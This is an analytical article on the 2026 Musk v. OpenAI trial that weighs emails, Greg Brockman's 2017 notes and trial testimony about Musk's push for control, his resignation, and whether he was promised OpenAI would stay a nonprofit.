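Brockman told jurors that Musk's mood changed at a tense meeting in 2017 when Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't agree to him having "unilateral control". Musk came around the table, and "I actually thought he was going to hit me", Brockman said, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Instead, Musk took a painting of a Tesla and stormed out. Sutskever had painted it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026).

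Reporters differed on what made Musk angry. CNBC, as summarized in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*, linked his anger to the discussion of equity stakes. It also reported that he demanded to know when his co-founders would leave the company.

None of these accounts gives a date for the meeting, so it is hard to place among the emails. On September 13, Musk praised their discussions about equity and the board and wrote, "I have a really good feeling about this." Either he had calmed down by then or the meeting came later. Brockman was also recalling the meeting more than eight years afterward, when Musk was suing him. His account is believable, since Musk's email of September 20 is angry too, but it is evidence of how the bargaining went, not of why Musk resigned the next year.

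### Mars and Musk's children

No document supports the post's claims that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and that he talked about his children controlling AGI.

OpenAI has described the Mars remark in two ways. In December 2024, it said Musk had told them on a call that he "didn't care about equity personally" but needed the $80 billion. In January 2026, it said he felt he "needed and deserved majority equity". Brockman supported the general point, testifying that Musk wanted control partly to help pay for a city on Mars and partly because he disliked not having it, citing his experience with two earlier companies, Zip2 and SolarCity.

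Brockman's notes from November 6, 2017 also show that Mars came up at the time as a rival use for Musk's money. After talking to Zilis, Brockman wrote that Musk wouldn't risk his own money on OpenAI and was "not going to give up on mars". The $80 billion figure still depends on what Musk's opponents remember.

Altman told jurors that the co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman recalled Musk saying he hadn't given it much thought, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called the moment "hair-raising". Axios reported Altman as saying that Musk wanted his control to pass to his children, but the words Altman attributed to Musk are much more tentative and sound like an offhand answer to an awkward question. The question was reasonable, because Musk's proposal had no provision for who would control AGI after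 him.

### The October terms

Musk's September 20 email left the nonprofit as the only option, and he wanted the others to commit to it. OpenAI says that in early October, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that committing meant giving Musk two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some period, and signing a non-solicit, a promise not to recruit colleagues away after leaving. According to OpenAI, Zilis also said that Musk might still consider a B-corp with them, but not for another six to nine months.

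OpenAI hasn't published a message with these terms, but other evidence supports two of them. In his email, Musk had demanded a commitment to stay, and the co-founders had mentioned a non-solicit in theirs. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy took Zilis through the evidence that Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to stay for two years or to refrain from recruiting.

The demand for two more seats is the part most relevant to control, and only OpenAI's account supports it. Any large donor who feared paying for someone else's startup might ask the key people to stay. Asking for extra votes at the same time would suggest that Musk still wanted more power over OpenAI, even as a charity with no shares.

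OpenAI says the two men considered the terms but did not accept them. They doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money, and worried that Musk could start a competitor without consequences.

According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that Musk also cut off his $5 million quarterly donations after he didn't get his way, leaving OpenAI with very little time before its money ran out. In March 2024, OpenAI gave a slightly different account, saying Musk withheld funding in the middle of the negotiations and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations.

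The earlier version fits the figures better. The judge puts Musk's total at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office space. That leaves about $25 million, roughly enough for five quarterly gifts. Ortutay says Musk stopped giving in May 2017, which could well be right for the gifts, though it can't be right for the rent. If so, the next gift was due in August, weeks before Musk announced that he would stop funding OpenAI.

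### The Tesla proposal

By November, the co-founders were discussing whether OpenAI should become part of Tesla. OpenAI says Musk proposed this after the for-profit talks failed, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would then grow exponentially. Brockman testified that Musk wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI and fund it.

Brockman's notes from November 6 show that the three took the idea seriously. Altman thought it would depend on how much OpenAI came to rely on Tesla, and could "imagine a way that works". Sutskever didn't want to be locked in. Brockman concluded, in a line OpenAI quotes in its commentary, that they would have preferred the B-corp, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla". Altman also wanted Musk to stay on board and "not go to war".

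Zilis testified that a Tesla board seat for Altman was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026).

Musk ran Tesla, so a merger would have given him much of what he'd failed to get in September. Brockman and Sutskever had already warned in their September 20 email that if OpenAI's side bought the chip designer Cerebras through Tesla, as they expected, the chips would belong to a company with a duty to maximize shareholder returns, which was not OpenAI's mission. The same objection applies more strongly to merging OpenAI itself into Tesla.

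Musk was still promoting the idea of attaching OpenAI to Tesla within weeks of his resignation. In early February 2018, he forwarded an email that suggested OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that Tesla's income would pay for the research. He called this "exactly right" and described Tesla as "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". The judge lists the "cash cow" proposal among the options from 2017 and attributes it to Musk, but according to OpenAI, the phrase came from the email he forwarded in 2018. Who wrote it matters little, because Musk agreed with it.

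### The coin offering

In January 2018, the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organization creates a digital currency and sells units of it, called tokens, to the public. Buyers hope to use the tokens for a future service or resell them at a higher price, and they usually get no shares or votes. ICOs were popular during the cryptocurrency boom of 2017 and 2018. The idea probably appealed to OpenAI partly because an ICO could have raised a huge sum without giving any single investor control.

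OpenAI says that in the middle of the month, Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraise, agreed they should do the ICO, and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. TokenPost's *Elon Musk Once Backed an OpenAI ICO Plan During Early Crypto Boom* attributes his support to call transcripts from January 2018. OpenAI's blog post contains no such transcripts, only the company's summary.

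Musk's rejection of the plan, however, is in writing. On January 31 he told the others, "I have considered the ICO approach and will not support it". He thought it would cause a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone connected with it, and called it "an unwise diversion". Brockman replied that he respected the decision and that it matched "the evolution of our own thinking". Musk may still have backed the ICO two weeks earlier, but the messages read slightly more like the end of a discussion than the reversal of an agreement.

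### "Certain failure"

In the email rejecting the coin offering, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He named two possible ways forward, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and thought they might do both at once. He said expanding OpenAI would require far more donations and "highly credible people" on its board, which he described as very weak. In its 2024 timeline, OpenAI summarizes him as saying that it would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla", but he didn't write that.

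He ended by saying that he had had trouble engaging with OpenAI in recent months because he was unhappy with how the others had managed things. He warned that either they fixed the problems and he became much more involved, or his involvement would "drop to near zero" and he would publicly reduce his association. He would not accept that "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality".

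Brockman replied that night with a plan that suggested six possible board members and growth from about 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. He also mentioned that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering. Musk resigned less than three weeks later, so he apparently didn't wait long to see what came of Altman's work. OpenAI complains in the post that he quit even though it had told him about that work.

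### The resignation and the later payments

Musk left the board on February 20, 2018, and said goodbye at a staff meeting the same day. According to OpenAI, he told employees to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, the only company he believed could get that much money.

Testimony from Joshua Achiam, a young researcher who was there, supports the part about Tesla. He told the court that he had challenged Musk because Musk's plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded like an unsafe and reckless race. Musk "snapped and called me a jackass", Achiam said, as quoted in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026).

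In describing Musk's exit, the post also says that he gave OpenAI a "0% chance of success" without billions of dollars. The documented 0% figure comes from an email he sent on December 26, 2018, ten months after he resigned, in which he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." His January 2018 email was nearly as bleak, so the misplaced date doesn't distort his opinion much.

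Altman testified that Musk's departure boosted morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). But Bloomberg Government also quotes Altman as saying that people worried about funding and wondered whether Musk "would take a vengeance on us".

Musk didn't fully leave at first. When he resigned, he agreed to "continue to donate and advise", and over the next three years he paid just under $10 million for OpenAI's offices, with the last payment on September 14, 2020. The payments were smaller than his quarterly gifts had been, but they added up to a lot of money to give an organization whose leaders had just refused him control. Zilis called the split a "weird halfway breakup", which seems about right.

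### Lost control, money or Tesla?

The documents best support the explanation that Musk left because he didn't believe in the funding plan. In Brockman's notes from November 6, Musk complains that he hadn't expected to be "70% of the cash contributions" and says that "no one's gonna give you this amount of money". He repeated the point in his own emails in January, February and December 2018. He was wrong about what OpenAI could eventually raise, but he seems to have believed what he said. According to Quartz, Altman also testified at the trial that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have preferred an answer about control.

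The same notes contain the best evidence against the idea that Musk left mainly over control. He told the others to try to raise the money, and said that to attract donors he would give them "any fancy title" and "diminish my own title". He doesn't sound like someone who would stay only if he were in charge. But he could give up a title without giving up votes, and if OpenAI is right about the October terms, he had asked for two more votes only a month earlier.

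According to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), Musk said he was leaving because of a conflict with Tesla. The conflict was real, since Tesla was developing AI and competing with OpenAI for researchers. In 2017 Musk had helped Tesla hire Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI, and Zilis faced questions about emails in which Musk considered taking several more. When Savitt asked about his recruiting for his other companies, Musk replied, "I believe it's a free world." But he had the same conflict throughout 2017 and did not resign. It became impossible to manage only when he decided to build AGI at Tesla, a decision he made because he thought OpenAI was going to fail.

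Control was probably still part of the reason. Musk could have stayed on the board while the others tried to raise money, as he had encouraged them to do in November. According to California Insider, Altman testified that Musk had lost confidence and also "didn't want to be associated with something he couldn't control". Musk came close to writing the same thing in January, when he refused to let people think he had more influence than he did. If he had held the majority he asked for in September, he would more likely have replaced the management than resigned.

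## Did Musk's brief quote Brockman's notes out of context?

The brief quoted some of Brockman's notes out of context. Musk's lawyers copied Brockman's words accurately, apart from ending one sentence three words early, but they presented four quotations as evidence of a plan Brockman was hiding. In the fuller text, he wrote the line about "a lie" while deciding not to make a promise he might break, and the "morally bankrupt" line is an argument against taking OpenAI away from Musk. The lines about wanting a B-corp and about not being honest with Musk look roughly as bad for OpenAI in context as they did in the brief. OpenAI's longer extracts also include an admission that Brockman and at least one other co-founder wanted Musk out, which isn't in the passages OpenAI was responding to.

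### The notes from November 6

By November 6, 2017, the founders had been stuck for more than six weeks. Musk had ended the for-profit talks and wanted the others to commit to the nonprofit. Altman and Brockman had sent word in September that they were happy to continue with it, but they hadn't accepted his terms. Musk was also pressing them to join Tesla.

The notes cover several conversations. As OpenAI prints them, they begin with Altman, Sutskever and Brockman talking about Tesla, then record what Brockman and Sutskever concluded over breakfast. Brockman then works out what to tell Musk and writes down a question from Zilis. After an ellipsis, the notes resume with Musk's side of a meeting, followed by Brockman's thoughts on how it went.

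Brockman therefore almost certainly wrote the lines about "a lie" and about honesty before he met Musk, and the "morally bankrupt" line afterwards. Musk's lawyers put all three in one paragraph without mentioning the meeting, so a reader can't tell that Brockman's mood changed a lot between the first two lines and the third.

### "We truly want the b-corp"

Musk's lawyers wrote that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". As proof, they quoted a note Brockman wrote after a meeting with Sutskever: "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp". The inserted "for-profit" is a fair explanation of "b-corp".

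OpenAI's post restores the conversation with Altman that comes before the passage Musk's brief quoted. Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone". He had "some pref for b-corp" but said he "can be made happy in the non-profit world". Altman described his own views as weakly held and cared most about keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated. He told them that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp".

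None of this changes what the quotation means. In the notes, Sutskever's flexible remarks come before the breakfast, and "truly want" describes the position he and Brockman reached after talking it over. The phrase is much stronger than anything Brockman records Sutskever saying, so Brockman may have been summarizing his own view more than Sutskever's.

The context weakens the case for the lawyers' word "plans". Brockman then wrote that they also wanted to get back to work, and that it was "not super clear how we get there". Wanting a B-corp without knowing how to get one is more of a hope than a plan, and people can hope for that while giving the nonprofit an honest try. OpenAI says the two men were open to staying in a nonprofit that could raise enough money, which is consistent with what Sutskever told Altman.

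The word "secretly" is harder to judge. OpenAI says that the preference "was not a secret" and that the two shared their thinking with Musk and his key staff, but it doesn't print a message from that autumn to prove this. Musk had negotiated over a B-corp himself in September, and OpenAI says the co-founders were still discussing one with Zilis in October, so he almost certainly knew they liked the idea. But he may well not have known that they were thinking of doing it without him, a possibility Brockman raises later in the same notes.

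### "Then it was a lie"

Musk's lawyers treated this line less fairly than any other in the two comparisons. They wrote that Brockman "privately fretted about concealing their plans from Musk", then quoted his remark that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

Even in the brief, a careful reader can see that Brockman was refusing to say something, but the lawyers left out the next line, where he works out what to say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". He was looking for a statement that would still be true if OpenAI became a B-corp a few months later, which is close to the opposite of worrying about concealment.

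He also expected things to look very different after two projects, a robot hand and a Dota program for full teams, and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". This helps explain why he was willing to test the nonprofit's fundraising first. But the remark is awkward for OpenAI, which usually says that in 2017 the cost of computing power left it little choice.

Brockman seems to have told Musk roughly what he had drafted. In the order on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers quotes a line from the same exhibit where he reports telling Musk that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". This accurately described their next step and didn't promise to stay a nonprofit forever, but it left out that they had just concluded that they truly wanted a B-corp. The judge lists concealment and nondisclosure among the elements of fraud in California, so avoiding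 a false statement wouldn't necessarily have been enough.

The timing gives Musk a better argument than the one his lawyers made with this quotation. Brockman had already sent word in September that he would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. If he couldn't honestly claim to be committed in November, jurors might ask whether he had meant it in September, and why he didn't correct the impression he had given. The note doesn't rule out that he meant it in September and then changed his mind, or that he thought "like to continue" promised very little.

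Gonzalez Rogers also paraphrased the line a little loosely. When she analyzed the fraud claim, she described Brockman as writing that he couldn't claim to be committed because that would be "a lie". This omits his "if", although she quotes the full sentence earlier in the order. Brockman thought the statement would turn out to be a lie if they created a B-corp within three months. He plainly considered that a real possibility, but he didn't write that they had decided to do it.

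OpenAI gives the word "committed" a narrower meaning. Its commentary says Brockman and Sutskever were considering whether to "commit" by accepting Musk's October terms, and felt it would be deceptive to accept them and later create a for-profit without his approval. Brockman's testimony about those terms, as reported by Piedmont Exedra, matches this account. The terms explain why Brockman was thinking about commitment. But in his note, a move to a B-corp, rather than quitting early or recruiting colleagues, would make the statement a lie, so he must have been using "committed" at least partly in its ordinary sense.

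OpenAI says that nobody told Musk they had accepted his terms "when they hadn't". That may be true, but Musk's complaint was about assurances that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and his co-founders could have given those without accepting any terms.

### "Just without him"

A few lines after drafting his statement for Musk, Brockman wrote that he was "not feeling so great about all of this" and that "the true answer is that we want him out". The passage quoted in Musk's brief doesn't include these remarks. OpenAI had little to lose by publishing them, because the judge had quoted them in her order the day before.

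The admission makes the draft statement look worse. Brockman had just decided to tell Musk about their concerns and the fundraising landscape, then wrote that the true answer was that they wanted him gone, which the draft leaves out. Few people would say that to their co-chair and largest donor, especially while hoping to avoid a fight. But Musk was deciding whether to resume his donations and whether to stay, and he would surely have wanted to know.

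Brockman then turned to what would happen if they went ahead. In the passage the brief quotes, he predicts that Musk's story will "correctly" be that they "weren't honest with him in the end" about their "still wanting to do the for profit". The brief ends the quotation there, but the sentence in the notes continues with "just without him".

In context, the sentence is hypothetical. Just before it, Brockman wrote that he "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight". He was imagining what Musk would say in that fight, not confessing to a lie he had already told. This softens the sentence only a little, because Brockman thought Musk's story would be correct, and it could only be correct if the co-founders kept their wishes from Musk.

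The three missing words, "just without him," help both sides. They help Musk because they show that Brockman was thinking about a for-profit that excluded the man who had provided most of the cash. They help OpenAI because, together with "still wanting," they make sense only if Musk already knew that his co-founders had wanted a for-profit with him. The shortened sentence makes Musk look like a donor who had no idea that anyone wanted a for-profit. The lawyers may not have intended this, but three words are too few to have been cut for space.

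The full sentence also limits what OpenAI can claim. If the co-founders had told Musk everything they were thinking, Brockman would have had no reason to expect that Musk could correctly accuse them of dishonesty. Musk probably knew that they liked the idea of a B-corp but didn't know that they wanted one without him.

### "Pretty morally bankrupt"

In the last quotation, Brockman writes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and "to convert to a b-corp without him", which would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers also cited this as an example of Brockman worrying about concealment.

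The sentence follows Brockman's account of the meeting and has nothing to do with concealment. Musk predicted that the fundraising would fail but encouraged them to try. Brockman thought this was "definitely the best this meeting could have gone". They now had a goal, and meeting it would show Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". Brockman's "realization" about stealing the nonprofit comes next. He had wanted Musk out before the meeting, but after it he had a moral objection to converting OpenAI without him.

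So the context reverses the point the lawyers used the line to make, but it doesn't change what the words mean. The quotation in the brief still shows that Brockman was condemning the idea. The brief also stops just before his last remark, that Musk is "really not an idiot". Brockman may have gained some respect for Musk's judgment or thought Musk would find out.

The line still harmed OpenAI at the trial, because it let Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argue that one of the defendants had once judged this kind of conduct the way Musk does. OpenAI created a for-profit without Musk in 2019, after he had resigned. Molo kept returning to the phrase "You can't steal a charity", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), and Brockman had also used the verb "steal" in his notes. That doesn't prove Brockman was deceiving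 Musk in November 2017. If anything, it suggests he wasn't.

*OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that Brockman, questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, said that in his notes he was referring to the idea of voting Musk off the board. He told jurors he had meant that doing so would "actually serve the mission" but would make it "hard to look at yourself in the mirror". Lopatto (2026), who followed the testimony live, reported that Brockman and Sutskever had decided against removing Musk because it felt wrong personally, even though it felt right for the mission.

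This explanation has some support in the notes. OpenAI quotes another line from the entry, about Sutskever feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out". Musk was still on the board, so converting OpenAI without him would presumably have required removing him first. But Brockman wrote about converting to a B-corp, and he didn't mention a vote in that sentence. His narrower reading is also convenient, because the co-founders never held the vote and so, on this reading, never did what he called morally bankrupt.

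### What OpenAI left out

The line about kicking Musk out and a list of options from later in Brockman's entry appear only in OpenAI's commentary. The options were, in order, a B-corp "w/ appropriate control structure", a "non-profit w/ lots of funding", and "us quitting and doing our own thing".

This list is some of OpenAI's best evidence. A well-funded nonprofit was the second choice, ahead of leaving, and taking the organization away from Musk isn't on the list. Someone who had already decided to betray a donor would probably have written a different one. Still, the first option leaves open whether Musk would be involved, and after the September quarrel an "appropriate" structure presumably meant one he didn't control. The third option was close to what Musk had feared in September, when he wrote that he might be providing "free funding" for his co-founders' startup.

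OpenAI prints nothing from before or after the list, so readers have to trust OpenAI about how it fits into the entry. OpenAI describes the list as ordered, and the items do look like first, second and third choices, but the numbers are in square brackets, which usually means that an editor added them.

Readers also can't see what OpenAI removed at the ellipsis. Part of it was probably Brockman's line about wanting to fundraise in the nonprofit, which comes from the same exhibit and is missing from OpenAI's extracts. The text after the ellipsis begins "he was like, ok. fundraising is super hard", which sounds like Musk's answer to that line. If so, OpenAI cut the beginning of the only conversation in the entry that shows what its founders told Musk. The omission may well be innocent, since the line does OpenAI little harm.

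The two entries that OpenAI ignored, both of which are in the judge's order, are more important. In one, Brockman calls the moment their only chance to "get out from Elon", doubts that Musk is the "glorious leader" he would pick, and asks, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI can fairly reply that this wasn't part of the November 6 entry and that the post offers only "a few examples". But OpenAI also says the story is very different with the surrounding context, which includes these lines.

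Sources disagree about when Brockman wrote about the $1 billion. The judge dates it to September 2017, and the Bay City News site Local News Matters to August. Sherwood News gives August 21, 2018, which must be a mistake for 2017, because Musk had left by the summer of 2018. *What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) places it just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

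The date makes a big difference. In August and early September, all four founders were openly negotiating over shares in a for-profit, and a founder could reasonably ask what his would be worth. Asking the same thing days after reassuring Musk about the nonprofit would look much more like double-dealing. The earlier date is more likely, because a companion passage the judge quotes discusses what they would lose by "accepting Elon's terms," and Musk withdrew those terms on September 20.

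The second entry is worse for OpenAI and has attracted less attention. Days after the November 6 meeting, Brockman wrote under the heading "our plan" that "it would be nice to be making ..." and that "we've been thinking that maybe we should flip to a for profit". Random Chaos' *Musk's lawyers grill OpenAI's Brockman over diary entries revealing profit motives*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, quotes a similar line from 2017, "making the money for us sounds great".

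Musk's lawyers would have done better to cite this entry as evidence of "other plans". Its heading mentions a plan, and Brockman wrote the entry after telling Musk that they wanted to fundraise in the nonprofit and after calling a conversion without Musk morally bankrupt. The entry also suggests that money was part of the attraction, whereas OpenAI's post attributes the founders' interest in a for-profit entirely to the needs of the mission. The "maybe" counts in Brockman's favor, and the judge's excerpt doesn't show whether the plan included Musk.

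### The $1 billion question at the trial

Musk's lawyers had already questioned Brockman about the notes at his deposition. The judge cites the transcript beside the lines about $1 billion and wanting a B-corp, but she doesn't quote any explanation he gave. Reporters recorded the explanations he gave at the trial on May 4 and 5, 2026.

Molo called Brockman as part of Musk's case. According to Local News Matters, he first had Brockman agree that he owned a stake in OpenAI worth close to $30 billion and had contributed no money to get it. Molo then turned to the question about $1 billion and suggested that Brockman had been worrying about his own fortune when the nonprofit needed funding.

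Brockman disagreed. He said the founders had already recognized that they needed a for-profit, and he was facing "a fork in the road". They could accept Musk's terms, or reject them and start their own company while Musk started his. "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good", he recalled thinking, as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. After that, he wouldn't have cared which path paid more. He later said the line was really about which choice would make him happy to get out of bed and do the work.

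The first explanation fits the notes well. Brockman was comparing two deals, one of which specified his share. He and Sutskever had proposed 11% each for themselves and a bare majority for Musk. Brockman's stake would have been worth $1 billion once the company's valuation reached about $9 billion, or somewhat higher if new investors had diluted his share. The second explanation is much less convincing because the question starts with "Financially", which indicates that he was asking about money.

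Molo asked why, if $1 billion was enough, Brockman hadn't donated the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman answered that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI with "blood, sweat and tears" since Musk left. Molo asked whether it took $30 billion to get him out of bed, and Brockman replied, "That is not what I'm saying". When OpenAI's lawyers objected to the repeated questions, Gonzalez Rogers said Brockman "hasn't really answered the question". Brockman eventually conceded that he hadn't given the money back. He also testified that he had asked Altman how to donate, Sherwood News reported.

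This damaged Brockman as a witness and fitted Musk's broader claim that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves from a charity. Brockman defended himself by saying that the nonprofit had done far better than he had, with a stake OpenAI now valued at about $200 billion. But the $30 billion is weak evidence of what he intended in 2017. Nobody could have foreseen it then, and keeping it in 2026 doesn't show that he lied to a donor nine years earlier.

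### What private notes can prove

When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him, Brockman described the journal as "stream of thought" and a place to "puzzle things out", and said it contained contradictory statements. Piedmont Exedra reported that the part covering six weeks of August and September 2017 filled about a hundred typed pages. Someone who writes that much during a difficult negotiation is likely to try out ideas that he later drops.

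The November 6 notes support his account. In a single entry, Brockman wants Musk out, records Sutskever's view that removing him would be immoral, and is delighted by a meeting with him. Between two paragraphs about Musk, he writes "policy gradients", a technique for training AI. A single line from notes like these shows only that Brockman had a thought. Repetition, or some sign that he had made up his mind, would be needed to show what he believed.

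By that standard, the notes are strong evidence that Brockman wanted a B-corp. He called it a conclusion, ranked it first and returned to it days later. They are also fairly strong evidence that he wanted to be free of Musk, since he had already written about getting "out from Elon" in late summer or autumn. They are much weaker evidence that he set out to deceive Musk. The line that comes closest is about an imagined fight, and shortly before it he was trying to avoid making a false statement.

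Where Brockman's testimony conflicts with the plain wording of his private notes, as it does on "morally bankrupt", the notes deserve more weight. He had little reason to mislead himself when he wrote them in 2017, but by the time he testified in 2026 he had a $30 billion stake and his job to protect. Musk's lawyer asked him how often he had rehearsed an explanation before taking the stand, according to ABC7 News's live updates from the trial.

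But to prove fraud, Musk had to show, in addition to a state of mind, a false statement or concealment that he reasonably relied on and that caused him a loss. In California, a promise counts as a false statement if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it. Brockman's notes help show what he intended, but they record only a little of what he said and can't show that Musk believed him.

The timing of Musk's gifts further limits the notes' value as evidence. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that a donor who dislikes how a charity spends his money generally has no remedy except to stop giving, unless he can prove that someone lied to him when he gave. Musk had probably made his last quarterly donation before Brockman wrote any of these lines. Only the payments for office space, roughly a quarter of the total, came later. A lie in November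 2017 could have helped secure that money, but not the millions Musk had already given. Jurors didn't have to decide what the notes prove, because they found that Musk had sued too late.

The notes are weaker evidence against Altman, who didn't write them. They record him telling the others that he would figure out a B-corp if the nonprofit wouldn't make them happy. He had written to Musk in September that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", but if he would give it up to please his colleagues, he can't have been very attached to it. Still, Brockman was writing down someone else's remarks in a hurry, and Altman also said that he wanted Musk to stay.

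## Was Musk told OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and when did he learn otherwise?

Between September 2017 and January 2018, Musk's co-founders told him several times that they liked the nonprofit structure or wanted to keep it. No message made public so far contains a promise to keep it permanently. By April 2018 he was being told about a planned subsidiary with investors, and by March 2019 he knew that OpenAI had a for-profit arm.

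This timeline weakens much of Musk's case, but it doesn't prove the post's claim that "No one ever lied to Elon". Brockman and Sutskever seem to have kept something important from him that autumn, and Musk also describes spoken assurances that nobody can now check.

### The ultimatum

The January 2026 post doesn't include the email in which Musk ended the September talks, although OpenAI had published it in full in December 2024. Musk told his co-founders to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he would be a "fool" paying for their startup. The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that jurors saw this email during his testimony.

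Praise for the nonprofit structure, a mild remark in most conversations, carries more weight in these replies because they answered an email in which Musk had just made his funding conditional on that structure.

Still, Musk didn't ask for a promise that OpenAI would be a nonprofit forever. The commitment "to stay" most naturally means that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't leave. He feared they would use his money to build a team and then take that team elsewhere. He also didn't forbid them from starting a for-profit, as long as they did it outside OpenAI.

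Musk may also have had less funding to withhold than the email suggests. OpenAI said in its motion for summary judgment that his significant funding ended in August 2017, a month before the email. If so, he was telling them what it would take for him to resume it.

### What his co-founders told him

The timestamps in OpenAI's copy of the exchange are wrong. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online transcription of court exhibits and emails OpenAI released, has the correct sequence. Musk sent the ultimatum on the afternoon of September 20, and Altman replied with one line at 9:17 the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

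Brockman's answer reached Musk through Zilis, who wrote to Musk on September 22 that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure". (Gonzalez Rogers describes this as an assurance Brockman emailed to Zilis, but the transcription shows Zilis writing to Musk.) Zilis added that the two men knew they would need to guarantee that they wouldn't "go off doing something else". Musk replied, "Ok".

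That evening Zilis reported that Altman was "Great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it", but wanted ten days away to decide how far he could trust Brockman and Sutskever. She added that almost everyone at OpenAI had apparently heard in the past day that "the for-profit structure is not happening".

OpenAI leaves this last remark out of the post, and the judge doesn't mention it in her order, but it is the closest these emails come to a plain statement of fact about the structure. It was probably true, since the deal with Musk had fallen through. It would also have given him good reason to think the question was settled.

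The same email makes it more believable that Brockman and Sutskever were sincere. They thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, and said Holden Karnofsky's offer might be $100 million. These sums were far below the $10 billion they later discussed, but would have funded a nonprofit lab for some time.

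In November, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to get more results and raise money within the nonprofit. On January 31, 2018, Brockman answered Musk's email about "certain failure" with a long plan for expanding OpenAI. He called the moral high ground their "biggest tool" and wrote that to keep it, they must "Try our best to remain a non-profit".

### Did any of this amount to a promise?

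OpenAI's lawyers described the September messages as "at best, expressions of present feeling", and the wording fits that description. Altman wrote that he was enthusiastic, and Zilis reported what the others would like. People can change their minds between September and November without having lied. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Savitt told jurors that there was no record of a promise to Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever. The published emails support his claim.

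A statement about feelings can still be a lie if the speaker doesn't have them. Brockman's private doubts date from early November, six weeks after Zilis relayed his answer, so they're only indirect evidence of what he felt in September. There is even less evidence that Altman was pretending.

Zilis's mention of a guarantee also helps OpenAI. Musk knew from her email that his co-founders had expressed a preference but had not yet made a commitment. According to the post, he asked for one in October and they never accepted his terms. If that's right, he could hardly have believed he already had one.

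Brockman's January email comes closer to a promise because it concerns the future. But he promised only to try, and he did so while setting out a plan for the organization rather than in response to a demand from Musk. He also told Musk in the email that potential backers were much keener to invest than to donate, and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. Musk could have worked out that investors would want a return.

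Musk had also just been considering the coin offering, which OpenAI says would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. On January 21, Altman warned him that members of the safety team had concerns about it and proposed consulting the whole staff. Musk replied, "Absolutely". He was clearly following the plan, although the emails don't show whether he knew about the subsidiary. A nonprofit that owns a for-profit company is still a nonprofit, so Brockman may have seen no conflict between "remain a non-profit" and taking investors' money, though a donor might well have understood the phrase differently.

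Musk has a stronger complaint about what his co-founders didn't tell him. OpenAI answers that Musk and his staff knew of the preference for a B-corp. That is an adequate answer for September, when he was negotiating one himself. But he had since heard that his co-founders would like to continue with the nonprofit and that the for-profit wasn't happening, so he wouldn't have known from September that they had returned to the idea in November.

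In the post, OpenAI writes "No one ever lied to Elon," then makes the narrower point that nobody falsely claimed to have accepted his terms. It doesn't address whether his co-founders misled him by letting him rely on an outdated answer.

### What Musk heard in 2018

Musk kept receiving news of OpenAI after he resigned, mostly from Zilis. On March 25, 2018, she emailed him that OpenAI had dropped the digital currency. Altman was instead considering taking investment from four or five large companies, with their return capped at 50 times what they put in, and wanted to discuss it with Musk in more detail. In the same email, Zilis reminded Musk to send Altman a formal resignation backdated to February 20, so he was apparently still a director on paper.

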